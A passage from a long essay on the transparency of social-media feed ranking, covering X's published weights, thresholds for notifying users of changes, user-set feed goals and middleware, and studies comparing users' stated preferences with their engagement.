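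X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which shows people the labels that may have limited the reach of their accounts or posts. In a statement quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), the company said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". But users need at least ten posts in the past month to use the tool, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, so people who only read their feeds cannot use it. Those who qualify receive a raw data file, which Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) ("X's shadowbans become more visible without really becoming clearer") describes as difficult for anyone unused to opening such files.

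Since August, X seems to have kept its published weights much more up to date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists five successive values for the weight on "not interested", the button for rejecting a post. The weight goes from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Mick is only one enthusiast, however, and he could not find the switch in the public code that controls whether another of the changes is live.

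His list also shows how hard the numbers are to interpret. He says that "not interested" now lowers a post's score more, and its weight has grown by 29 per cent. But only the ratio between weights matters, and he gives the weight on a like as 0.708, whereas Antipov gave 0.5 in August. If both are right, the penalty has fallen from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. X's problem in 2023 was an outdated table, but by December 2026 it was publishing numbers that even a diligent reader could easily misread, taking a smaller penalty for a larger one.

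X has said much less about effects. The August release shows how the system scores a post, but not whether cutting the reply weight left users better informed, calmer or more inclined to stay.

### Would openness help spammers?

Companies have a serious reason to keep weights secret, because spammers will use them. If copying a link counts as much as 40 likes, someone will beg readers to copy the link. Narayanan raised this risk in 2023, and X presumably had a similar concern when it withheld the weights in January.

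Knowing the weights helps a spammer less than one might expect, because the system applies them to predictions rather than raw counts. A group that organises a mass report can't simply subtract 234 points from a post for each report. Antipov reports, citing X's notes, that a report mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. People who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should therefore have little effect.

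Platforms can also penalise the tricks directly. X's code ignores the video score for very short clips, so people can't gain points by attaching a two-second video to a text post. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick reports that such a post can lose the points for that kind of engagement, but he couldn't confirm that X had fully switched this on.

These defences cost money and will sometimes catch innocent posts, so some secrecy is reasonable, particularly about the exact cut-offs that identify spam. The case for secrecy is weaker for weights and weakest for goals, since a spammer gains almost nothing from knowing that a feed now aims at satisfaction instead of viewing time. Secrecy also doesn't prevent attempts to game the system. After the January release, which omitted the weights, many people on X posted advice on going viral. One post, viewed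 more than 350,000 times, told people to "raise the vibrations of X". Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from the code.

### Do nudges survive disclosure?

Experiments on nudges suggest that a well-meaning company need not worry that telling people about a change will spoil it. However, the best-known experiments are several years old, and none of the experiments described here involved a feed.

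In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had some choices already filled in. The researchers told some people about these defaults beforehand and others afterwards, and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these messages significantly weakened the default's effect.

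If the same holds for ranking, a company can't easily justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would stop a beneficial change from working. It probably does hold, because a reordered feed influences people mainly through which posts they see, and knowing about the new order doesn't bring back the missing ones. But this should also worry supporters of disclosure, because knowing about a default doesn't make it harmless to people's autonomy if it still sways them. Disclosure removes the concealment that Susser and colleagues object to, but it may not remove the weakness that the influence exploits.

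### A threshold for notice

Platforms run thousands of small experiments, and nobody could read a notice about each one. So disclosure needs a threshold, which should depend on how much the feed changes. The company can measure this by taking a sample of users, ranking the same posts with the old and new weights while keeping the model's predictions fixed, and counting how many of the first twenty posts differ.

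A reasonable rule would require notice of any change to the goal itself, even if few posts move, and of any change to the weights that replaces more than a tenth of those twenty posts for the typical user. A tenth is arbitrary, as any figure would be, but a company could publish the one it uses. Smaller changes to the weights would go into a public log.

The company should compare the new weights with those it last told users about, not with last week's. Otherwise it could make a large change in small, undisclosed steps. The first two increases Mick lists for "not interested" were exactly 10 per cent each, and eight such increases would more than double a weight.

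Short trials on a small share of users need a lighter rule, because announcing a trial in advance could distort the results. The company could tell everyone that it runs trials, limit how long they last, and afterwards inform anyone whose feed passed the threshold. These steps would not be enough for a trial like the emotional contagion experiment, for which Facebook should have asked users for consent first.

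A bug fix will usually need only a line in the log. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled people's main feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). The fix restored the feed X had intended, so the goal had not changed. But the company decides what to call a bug, and it could describe an unpopular decision as one. The log entry should therefore state what went wrong and for how long, and a fault that changed feeds as noticeably as this one deserves a notice too.

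A change to the weight on comments needs a notice only if it is large enough. X's cut in the reply weight was large. If the weight on a like stayed at 0.5, a reply went from being worth 27 likes to being worth 10. Suppose post A again has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post C has a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment. Measured in likes, C would have ranked above A under the old ratio, with 0.57 to A's 0.47, but it ranks below A under the new one, with 0.23 to A's 0.30. Only X can count how many real posts changed places, but a cut of this size very probably passes the threshold. The notice could be one sentence at the top of the feed telling users that replies now count for less than half as much as before.

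A switch from viewing time to reported satisfaction always needs advance notice, even though most users would probably be pleased with the change. They need to know that their survey answers will steer the feed and that leaving a video running while they cook no longer will. A company that switches silently can also switch back silently when advertising revenue falls, and nobody could accuse it of abandoning a goal it had never announced.

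According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced two changes to X's ranking in October 2026, as the company made them. The changes moved the ranking away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. A post on his own account reaches many people, but a notice in the feed would reach everyone affected.

### Who would read the notices?

Most people ignore notices, and some don't know that their feed is ranked at all. In a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*, 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that software was choosing their posts. Many had assumed that friends whose posts they didn't see had left them out. When the researchers showed participants what Facebook had filtered, they were at first surprised and angry. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53 per cent of American adults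 who used Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't.

These figures are old, and the first comes from a very small group. Awareness is probably higher now that people have had years of TikTok, whose feed is clearly not a list of friends' latest posts. Still, Mozilla, writing well after both studies, cited evidence that many users were unaware of the ranking. Even users who know that software ranks the feed may not know what it ranks for.

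Low awareness is a good reason not to bury a notice in a company blog, as Meta did with Instagram's limit on political posts, but a weaker reason to give no notice at all. Journalists, researchers and rival companies read what most users skip, and one person who understands a change can tell thousands. Mick's thread is an example, despite its faults. A company that knows somebody will read the log also has to think about how each entry will look, which is what the publicity condition is meant to achieve.

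The harder objection is that a user who reads the notice may be unable to act on it. If X tells her that replies count for less, she still can't restore their old weight. Gahntz (2023), in *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations*, accepts much of this objection. He wants platforms to publish what they optimise for, but he also wants them to offer controls that work, and he complains that many existing controls are hidden or ineffective.

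Information alone still seems to have some effect. When Eslami and colleagues contacted their participants again two to six months later, the participants had become more active on Facebook and felt more in control of it, though they were no more satisfied. This is encouraging if they had learned to steer the feed, but less so if they only felt more in control, because a company could then win its users' trust by explaining its goal without ever letting them change it.

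## The view that users should set the goal themselves

Telling users that replies now count for less on X informs them about the company's goal but doesn't let them change it. Some researchers think users should be able to choose the goal themselves. This would require an objective control, which changes what the ranking tries to achieve, and not just a topic control such as Instagram's setting for political posts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) suggests channels that each rank posts for a purpose, such as learning the guitar, getting support from friends or joining lively conversations.

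People defend this kind of control on several grounds, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

### Authority over one's own ends

The simplest argument is that a person is entitled to decide what she wants to do with her time. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish two senses of autonomy. Descriptive autonomy is a set of capacities, such as acting on motives one recognises as one's own. Normative autonomy is a right to make choices about one's own life without others arbitrarily overriding them. Anyone who generally has the capacities has the right, even when she uses them badly. The argument therefore doesn't depend on users choosing well, and someone who wants a feed full of celebrity gossip has as much right to set that goal as someone who wants to learn physics.

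In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) argues that autonomy requires liberty, meaning freedom from controlling influences, and agency, the capacity to act intentionally. Recommenders often weaken both, partly because companies offer their services on "take it or leave it" terms. Varshney would measure this effect with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological scale that covers how far people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist control. Average scores across many users would show how well a system respects autonomy. But a control can make people feel autonomous without giving them any power. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects.

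It is less clear that users' authority over their own goals entitles them to have Facebook's software serve those goals. A restaurant doesn't have to cook whatever a diner decides to eat. The argument does show that a company that has accepted a user's goal should not replace it without telling them. But showing that the company must accept the goal requires a further premise, such as Donohue's point that many people depend on the platform.

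### Purposes that clicks do not show

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argue that designers of recommenders rely on users' behavior and neglect what users say. They cite an example from Neil Hunt of Netflix, where the main measure of success was whether people watched films. This measure could not distinguish viewers who benefited from the service from viewers who were addicted to it. More viewing records would not help if both groups produce the same ones.

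A user may watch videos about flats because she is moving, because she likes looking round other people's homes or because she can't sleep. She knows which reason applies. If she tells the system that she is looking for a flat, it can stop showing her these videos once she has found one.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Some considered preferences have no matching behaviour. For example, a user may want public debate to be good for democracy but cannot express that by clicking on a post.

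On this view, users should set the purpose of the feed, and the software should find posts that serve it. A beginner knows that she wants to learn the guitar but not which lessons would teach her. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behavioural data are very good at predicting what people will do, and that people may not know what they want until they see some possibilities.

### Binding a weaker self

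Suppose a user decides to give up "hate-reads", posts she reads because they infuriate her, but clicks on one two days later. A feed that learns from clicks will offer her more, whereas a feed with a fixed goal can ignore the lapse. Ekstrand and Willemsen want recommenders to support people's "better selves" in this way. They draw on a five-stage psychological model of habit change and say that in the last stage, keeping up the change, a recommender should avoid anything that might prompt a relapse.

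This argument can conflict with the argument from authority, because the person who clicks on Tuesday is also the user. If she can change the goal with one tap, it doesn't constrain her. If she can't change it for a month, the choice she made on Sunday binds her even if she has since changed her mind for good reasons. A day's delay would stop most impulsive changes and few considered ones. She should choose the length of the delay, since otherwise the company is deciding how far to trust her.

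A user's consent also affects whether a restriction is paternalistic. On Dworkin's definition, a company is paternalistic if it shuts off everyone's feed at midnight, but not if it enforces a cut-off that a user set for herself, because she has consented to it.

### A standard for judging the platform

Ekstrand and Willemsen observe that every recommender embeds somebody's values, since choosing a measure such as engagement is a judgement about what makes a recommendation good. They ask whose values these are and whether the designers state them openly. A user who has stated her own goal can check whether the feed meets it. If she has asked for news of her town and posts by her friends, she can count how many of the first twenty posts fit. If fourteen fit in May and only eight do in June, she has grounds for complaint, even if she doesn't know how the ranking works.

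User-set goals would also change what companies need to announce. If users set the goal, a new ranking weight that serves it better changes only the means, and a line in a public log would often be enough to disclose it. The company would still have to interpret the goal. If a user asks for news of her town, the company could decide that a sponsored post from a local shop counts, and a new interpretation like this can change her goal as much as openly replacing it would. Vague goals are also hard to check, because nobody can count the posts that "make me happier".

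### Three ways to share the power

A user could set her goal in the platform's settings, by choosing a ranker that someone else has built, or through a personal AI agent. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares feeds by who can host them, decide what they select and put posts into them. The table makes a similar comparison for goals.

| | Settings inside the platform | Third-party rankers | Personal AI agent |
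|---|---|---|---|
| Who words the goal? | The company, or the user within its limits | The ranker's creator | The user |
| Who runs the ranking? | The company | The creator or a toolmaker | The user or the agent's supplier |
| What information does the ranking draw on? | Everything the user does on the platform | Public posts, and any data the platform shares | What the user tells the agent, and posts it can reach |
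| Who could change the goal without telling her? | The company | The creator | The supplier, or someone who hijacks the agent |

Settings require the least effort from users, and the company already has the data needed to implement them. Cheng and colleagues propose letting people instruct the feed in plain language, so that it follows their conscious goals rather than their habits. They also suggest that users could choose from several audited ranking algorithms, modify them and compare the resulting feeds side by side. But the company would still decide which goals to accept and could withdraw the setting. A company that depends on advertising has little reason to let users choose a feed that helps them finish quickly and leave.

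According to *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (2024), middleware such as third-party rankers long depended on the major platforms' cooperation to spread. Bluesky, a smaller network, invites such middleware. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), the network's team faults opaque, centrally controlled algorithms rather than algorithms in general, and aims for an open marketplace of algorithms. Since 2023, anyone on Bluesky has been able to publish a custom feed for others to use.

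This makes leaving a feed much easier. A user who swaps one custom feed for another keeps her account and her friends, so she avoids most of the trap described in the TikTok study of students. But she has less choice than the number of feeds suggests. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 feeds, using likes as a rough count of subscribers. Among feeds with any likes, the median had three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. Of the 24 creators they interviewed, 23 relied at least partly on keywords. A feed that collects every post about gardening is closer to a topic control than to a new objective. As the researchers were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on the network. Many people who can choose a different kind of feed evidently still like the kind that big platforms offer.

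Custom feeds also reproduce the problem of undisclosed change on a smaller scale. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another creator pointed out that someone could buy a feed and use it to pursue an agenda, and "no one would ever know". Users can leave a custom feed more easily than Facebook, but no journalists monitor it for changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that creators show samples of what a feed includes and leaves out rather than publish the exact keywords, which would help spammers. The creators are mostly unpaid volunteers, and the developer of one popular tool told the researchers that donations no longer cover its server costs, so users can't rely on these feeds to keep running.

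Lazar and colleagues prefer an agent built on a large language model. The user tells it what she wants in ordinary language. It keeps a description of her preferences, which she can read and correct, and a record of what it has already shown her. It gathers posts from many sites and ranks them for her. The agent judges a post by its content instead of by how millions of people reacted to it, so it doesn't need a platform's behavioural records. Lazar and colleagues blame middleware's slow progress on the lack of these records, which platforms refuse to share, citing competition and data-protection law.

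*Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and predicts that the major platforms will stop them from browsing on users' behalf, though they could work on open networks such as Mastodon. An agent that knows a user's values well also gives whoever controls it great power. Lazar and colleagues accept that agents could become another way for technology companies to control people, and that hidden instructions in a malicious post could hijack one, but they argue that this is not clearly worse than the present situation. A company can change the instructions of an agent on its servers overnight, just as Facebook can alter a weight, whereas a user who runs the agent on her own device can keep the version she trusts. In 2025, Lazar and colleagues thought it plausible that personal devices could run that year's most capable models within two years.

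An agent on the user's own device therefore gives her the most control over her goal, if the platforms give it access. Settings could reach far more people much sooner, but they depend most on the good faith of the company whose power they are supposed to limit.

### Work and blame

Setting goals takes effort, and many people open a feed to avoid effort. Lazar and colleagues admit that they have no easy solution. For *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a tool for designing Bluesky feeds and asked ten people to compare three versions with increasing numbers of controls. The versions with more controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Several people found a simpler version more demanding, and being able to see and correct what the system had done mattered more than the number of controls. But Goyal and colleagues also warn of "preference debt", the later chore of clearing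 out instructions that no longer match what the user wants. A trial of a new tool with ten people can't show how many users would still be doing that chore a year later.

Letting users set the goal may also shift blame onto them. If a user's feed makes her miserable, the company will be tempted to say, particularly to regulators, that she chose it. This is a bad defense. Choosing a goal doesn't make her responsible for how the company pursues it, just as a taxi passenger who names a destination isn't responsible for how the driver gets there. A user who asks for fitness advice has not agreed to videos that make her ashamed of her body, and the company remains responsible for showing them. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2024) presents middleware as a complement to public policy and to reforms by the platforms, and user-set goals should be seen the same way.

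### Goals that the feed has shaped

A user who has spent two years on a feed that rewards quarrels may ask for more quarrels. Stray and colleagues note that what people say they prefer can reflect lowered expectations, and that people may want things that nobody offers them. They also cite several simulations in which recommenders shifted users' preferences towards the extremes. Leavy (2022), in *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, argues that such systems may already be undermining people's autonomy by changing their interests, and worries most about vulnerable users such as children. If the feed has produced the user's goal, letting the user set it may only continue the company's old objective.

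One possible reply draws on Bonicalzi and colleagues' account of autonomy, in which nobody's self is free of outside influence. A goal can still be a person's own even if it came from her friends or something she read. Bonicalzi and colleagues object to systems that override people's preferences, especially through manipulation or deception. A reasonable test is whether the user would still endorse her goal if she knew how she came to have it and had tried something else. The side-by-side comparison that Cheng and colleagues propose would help her find out.

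A feed that can shape what people say they want can also shape what they click on, so clicks are no more reliable than stated goals as evidence of what users want. And if a user's goal is suspect because the company's feed produced it, the company is poorly placed to correct it.

### Most people keep the default

Stray and colleagues report that most recommender controls are never used by more than a few per cent of people. If 3 per cent of users set a goal, the company still chooses for the other 97 per cent. User-set goals therefore can't replace the other safeguards, and the company still has to justify the default goal and announce any change to it.

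A platform could ask all new users to choose a goal before showing them anything. This would avoid a default, but somebody would still have to write the list of goals and decide what goes at the top, and many people would tap whatever gets them to their feed fastest. Asking would at least make them aware that the feed has a goal.

The setting has some value even to people who never use it. A user who knows she can easily change the default has a weaker complaint about it than a user who can't change it. This doesn't apply to someone who has never heard of the setting, so a company can't cite a control buried in a menu as evidence that its users are content.

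### Goals that harm other people

Users' authority to set their own goals doesn't extend to harming others. A platform should refuse to help a user find people to harass. This refusal isn't paternalistic, because the company is protecting the victims rather than the user. Rules that remove a post for everyone can handle many such cases, since the feed then applies the user's goal only to the posts that remain.

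Less extreme goals are harder to judge. A committed opponent of vaccines may ask for posts that support his view and pass them on to people who never asked for them. Lazar and colleagues think the general worry about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they agree with, is exaggerated, because people can already shut themselves in and most don't. But that doesn't make him less of a concern. Donohue's objection to letting people opt out of measures against misinformation applies here. The company could let him choose his goal and still demote false medical claims within it. It should tell him that it demotes them, or "harm to others" will become an excuse for refusing any goal that costs the company money.

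### Overriding a stated goal

Stray and colleagues pose a difficult case in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for people like her, but she has said that she wants to see them. They leave open whether the platform may, or must, override her wishes.

If the company pretends to follow her goal but quietly ranks the videos lower, solely for her own good, this is the clearest case of paternalism possible in a feed. Ryan's definition applies because the company disregards a wish she has stated. Dworkin's applies because the company misleads her about what the control does, and he counts deception as interference. The two definitions gave different results for the company that silently raised the weight on comments, but both apply here. This is also strong paternalism, since the company rejects her end and not just her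 means.

It may still be justified. Some of the philosophers whom Bonicalzi and colleagues discuss think people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own, and others think they must also be able to respond to good reasons. The user may meet the first standard but fail the second because of her illness. But the company could refuse openly by telling her that it won't rank for this goal and pointing her to help. That would still be paternalistic, but she could object or correct a mistaken inference about her health. If the company pretends to obey, she has no reason to suspect that her setting has no effect.

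Overriding a user's pattern of clicks is a much weaker case of paternalism than overriding her stated goal. Suppose she has stated no goal but often watches dieting videos, and the company ranks them lower for the sake of her health. The company may be acting against her wishes, but her clicks don't show whether she wants the videos or can't stop watching them. If she has asked for fewer and keeps clicking, the company is not being paternalistic when it ranks them lower, because it is doing what she asked.

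The company might instead keep showing her the videos because it thinks her clicks reveal what she really wants. According to Ekstrand and Willemsen, users who say one thing and do another may not understand their own desires, in which case following their behaviour will produce good recommendations. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case following it will entrench what they want to change. A company that assumes the first explanation is claiming to know the user's goals better than she does, even though ranking by clicks is usually seen as deferring to users. Under Ryan's definition, the company would be excused if it sincerely believed this, since it would be acting on what it thought she wanted. But to justify that belief, it would need evidence that people's behaviour is a better guide to their wishes than their words are.

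## Whether statements or behaviour better show what people want

A company that keeps showing dieting videos to a user who has asked for fewer of them is trusting her clicks over her words. Economists have also traditionally favoured behaviour over statements, partly because what people say they want may not predict what they do. That approach is harder to defend for feeds, because tapping on a post takes much less thought than most purchases. But surveys are unreliable too, and research on feeds suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's considered wishes far better than others.

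### Two selves and one screen

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying.

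Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically scrolls on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and allows for the time the impulsive self will waste there.

Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested;
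- W is the value of what she could have done with the time instead;
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested;
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

A visit has two phases. While the user wants to be there, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, impulse keeps her scrolling through another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

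posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user wants to see ten posts and gains 0.5 from each, so her benefit is 5 if nothing hooks her. The company then starts choosing posts that are harder to scroll away from but no more valuable.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
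|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Above about 0.83 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, viewing grows by 40 per cent while the user loses four-fifths of her benefit. A company that measured only viewing would think it was doing well until she suddenly quit.

The company could also have reached 14 posts by showing her things that held her interest for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, she views 14 posts because she wants to, and her benefit is 7. Her visit is the same length in both cases, so the company can't tell from it whether she gained 7 or 1. This problem arises even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. They point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked posts for the user would have the same difficulty if it relied only on her behaviour.

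Viewing can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse. If someone pads out a guitar course, each video teaches less and the learner needs more of them. With p at 0, if v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 videos instead of 10 and her benefit drops from 5 to 4.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is much of what a defender of behaviour would dispute, so it doesn't prove that people's statements are right. If the user's enjoyment of the four extra posts is worth more than what she gave up, she has gained from them. The model does show that, if people are divided in this way, more viewing can mean either more benefit or less, and a company would need other evidence to tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. In the example,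 the comparison would be between ten posts and 14.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to compare the two kinds of preference on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users from a website for paid online tasks. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

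The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
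| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose for them, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the ranking selected much angrier tweets and people said they slightly preferred the newest ones.

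Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person's feed would have contained if it had been ranked by stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they wanted less, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated. The tweets in these feeds expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in Twitter's.

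The drawback was that the new feeds were less partisan almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. They also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People who said they wanted less anger seem to have meant less anger at people like themselves.

The researchers found a partial remedy by breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. The designer's values affect the order only between tweets that a user has rated equally, so they don't override anything she said.

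Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, about half of them already chosen by engagement. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find polite ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study began on 11 February 2023, two days before Twitter reportedly multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, so the ranked feed may not have been ordered purely by engagement in those weeks.

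### Likes, follows and replies

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why engagement goes wrong. The researchers asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts X promoted. They then calculated how closely each set of posts matched the person's own ranking of values, on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order).

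The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). X's promotion of posts from those accounts was slightly opposed to their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

How well engagement fitted people's values also depended on the kind of engagement. The posts people liked fitted about as well as the accounts they followed, and the posts Democrats reposted fitted even better (0.41). The posts people replied to hardly fitted at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and X then treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same.

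The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally, and they have little evidence on replies. Only 149 people engaged with labelled posts during the 24 hours they recorded, and replies were less than 7 per cent of engagement. Still, the explanation fits the case of Facebook's angry face, which also gave objections the same effect as approval. If it is right, some of the conflict between what people say and what they do comes from the weights a company chooses, and X's cut in the weight on replies should have brought its feed closer to what people say they value.

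The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative. People choose in advance what they want to see when they follow an account, but they stop scrolling at a car crash without deciding to. A company can therefore use behaviour to judge what people want without treating a pause or an angry reply as a sign that they want more of the same.

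### What young adults chose for somebody else

People may also click on news that they consider bad. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied this among 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond to them as usual. Each then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers treated news sources as untrustworthy if they scored below 60 on NewsGuard's scale of 0 to 100.

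Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones but didn't engage with them any more. The study can't show how common this gap between coins and engagement is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who had no gap in order to interview those who did about how they understood it. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since a participant only had to respond to a low-quality post and give that type of content one coin or none. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 per post, so giving one coin was hardly a rejection.

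In the interviews, participants arranged posts from a set of 15 for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked posts by engagement. The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top, and resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did. Most participants found their own versions more satisfying.

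Four of the 20 built something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted to make a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

The participants kept about as much political variety as the engagement feed had, whereas the Twitter users' stated preferences would have removed much of it. One likely reason is that they were choosing for invented people, whom Kim and colleagues used so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. One participant wanted the invented reader to see both sides and form an independent opinion. This was an attempt to inform someone else, so it is weaker evidence of what the participant would want to read.

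A much larger dataset supports what the study found about behaviour. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. They found that a user's posts linking to lower-quality news consistently drew more engagement than the same user's posts linking to higher-quality news. They did not ask the people who engaged whether they wanted more news of that kind.

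### What platforms have learned by asking

Companies have far more data on this question than academics do, and some of it is now public. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms and from universities. Five of the platforms already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. They ask a small sample of users whether, for instance, a post was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

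These predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in real answers. They can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

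Platforms also score posts for quality, regardless of who is looking at them, and two long experiments tested the effects of using such scores. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown. In both cases, the change in behaviour seen in the first month later reversed. A company that relies on behaviour therefore still has to decide how long to observe it, and Cunningham and colleagues say that tests to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks.

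Newer work combines the two kinds of evidence. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google built for YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos. The model treats viewing, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of how much a person valued a video. It first estimates how much of each response can be predicted from the video's length, the user's habits and the session alone. It then splits what remains into how much the person watched, how strongly they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. Google leaves the strength of the response out of the ranking score, on the grounds that a strong reaction is not evidence of liking unless it is known to be positive. In live tests, the new ranking raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent.

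*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions in 18 countries. Asking people whether a video was worth their time did not help predict whether they would come back the next day, but asking how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised the prediction's accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. When Meta used predicted answers to the question about returning in its ranking for 14 days, visits rose very slightly and people reported fewer posts.

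This is good evidence that surveys contain information that clicks lack. But the successful question asks people to forecast their behaviour, not to say what they want. A user who can't keep away from a feed she regrets could honestly answer "very likely". The question about whether a video was worth her time comes closer to what she values. It failed only to predict whether she would return, which is what the company wants to know. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

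### The case for behaviour

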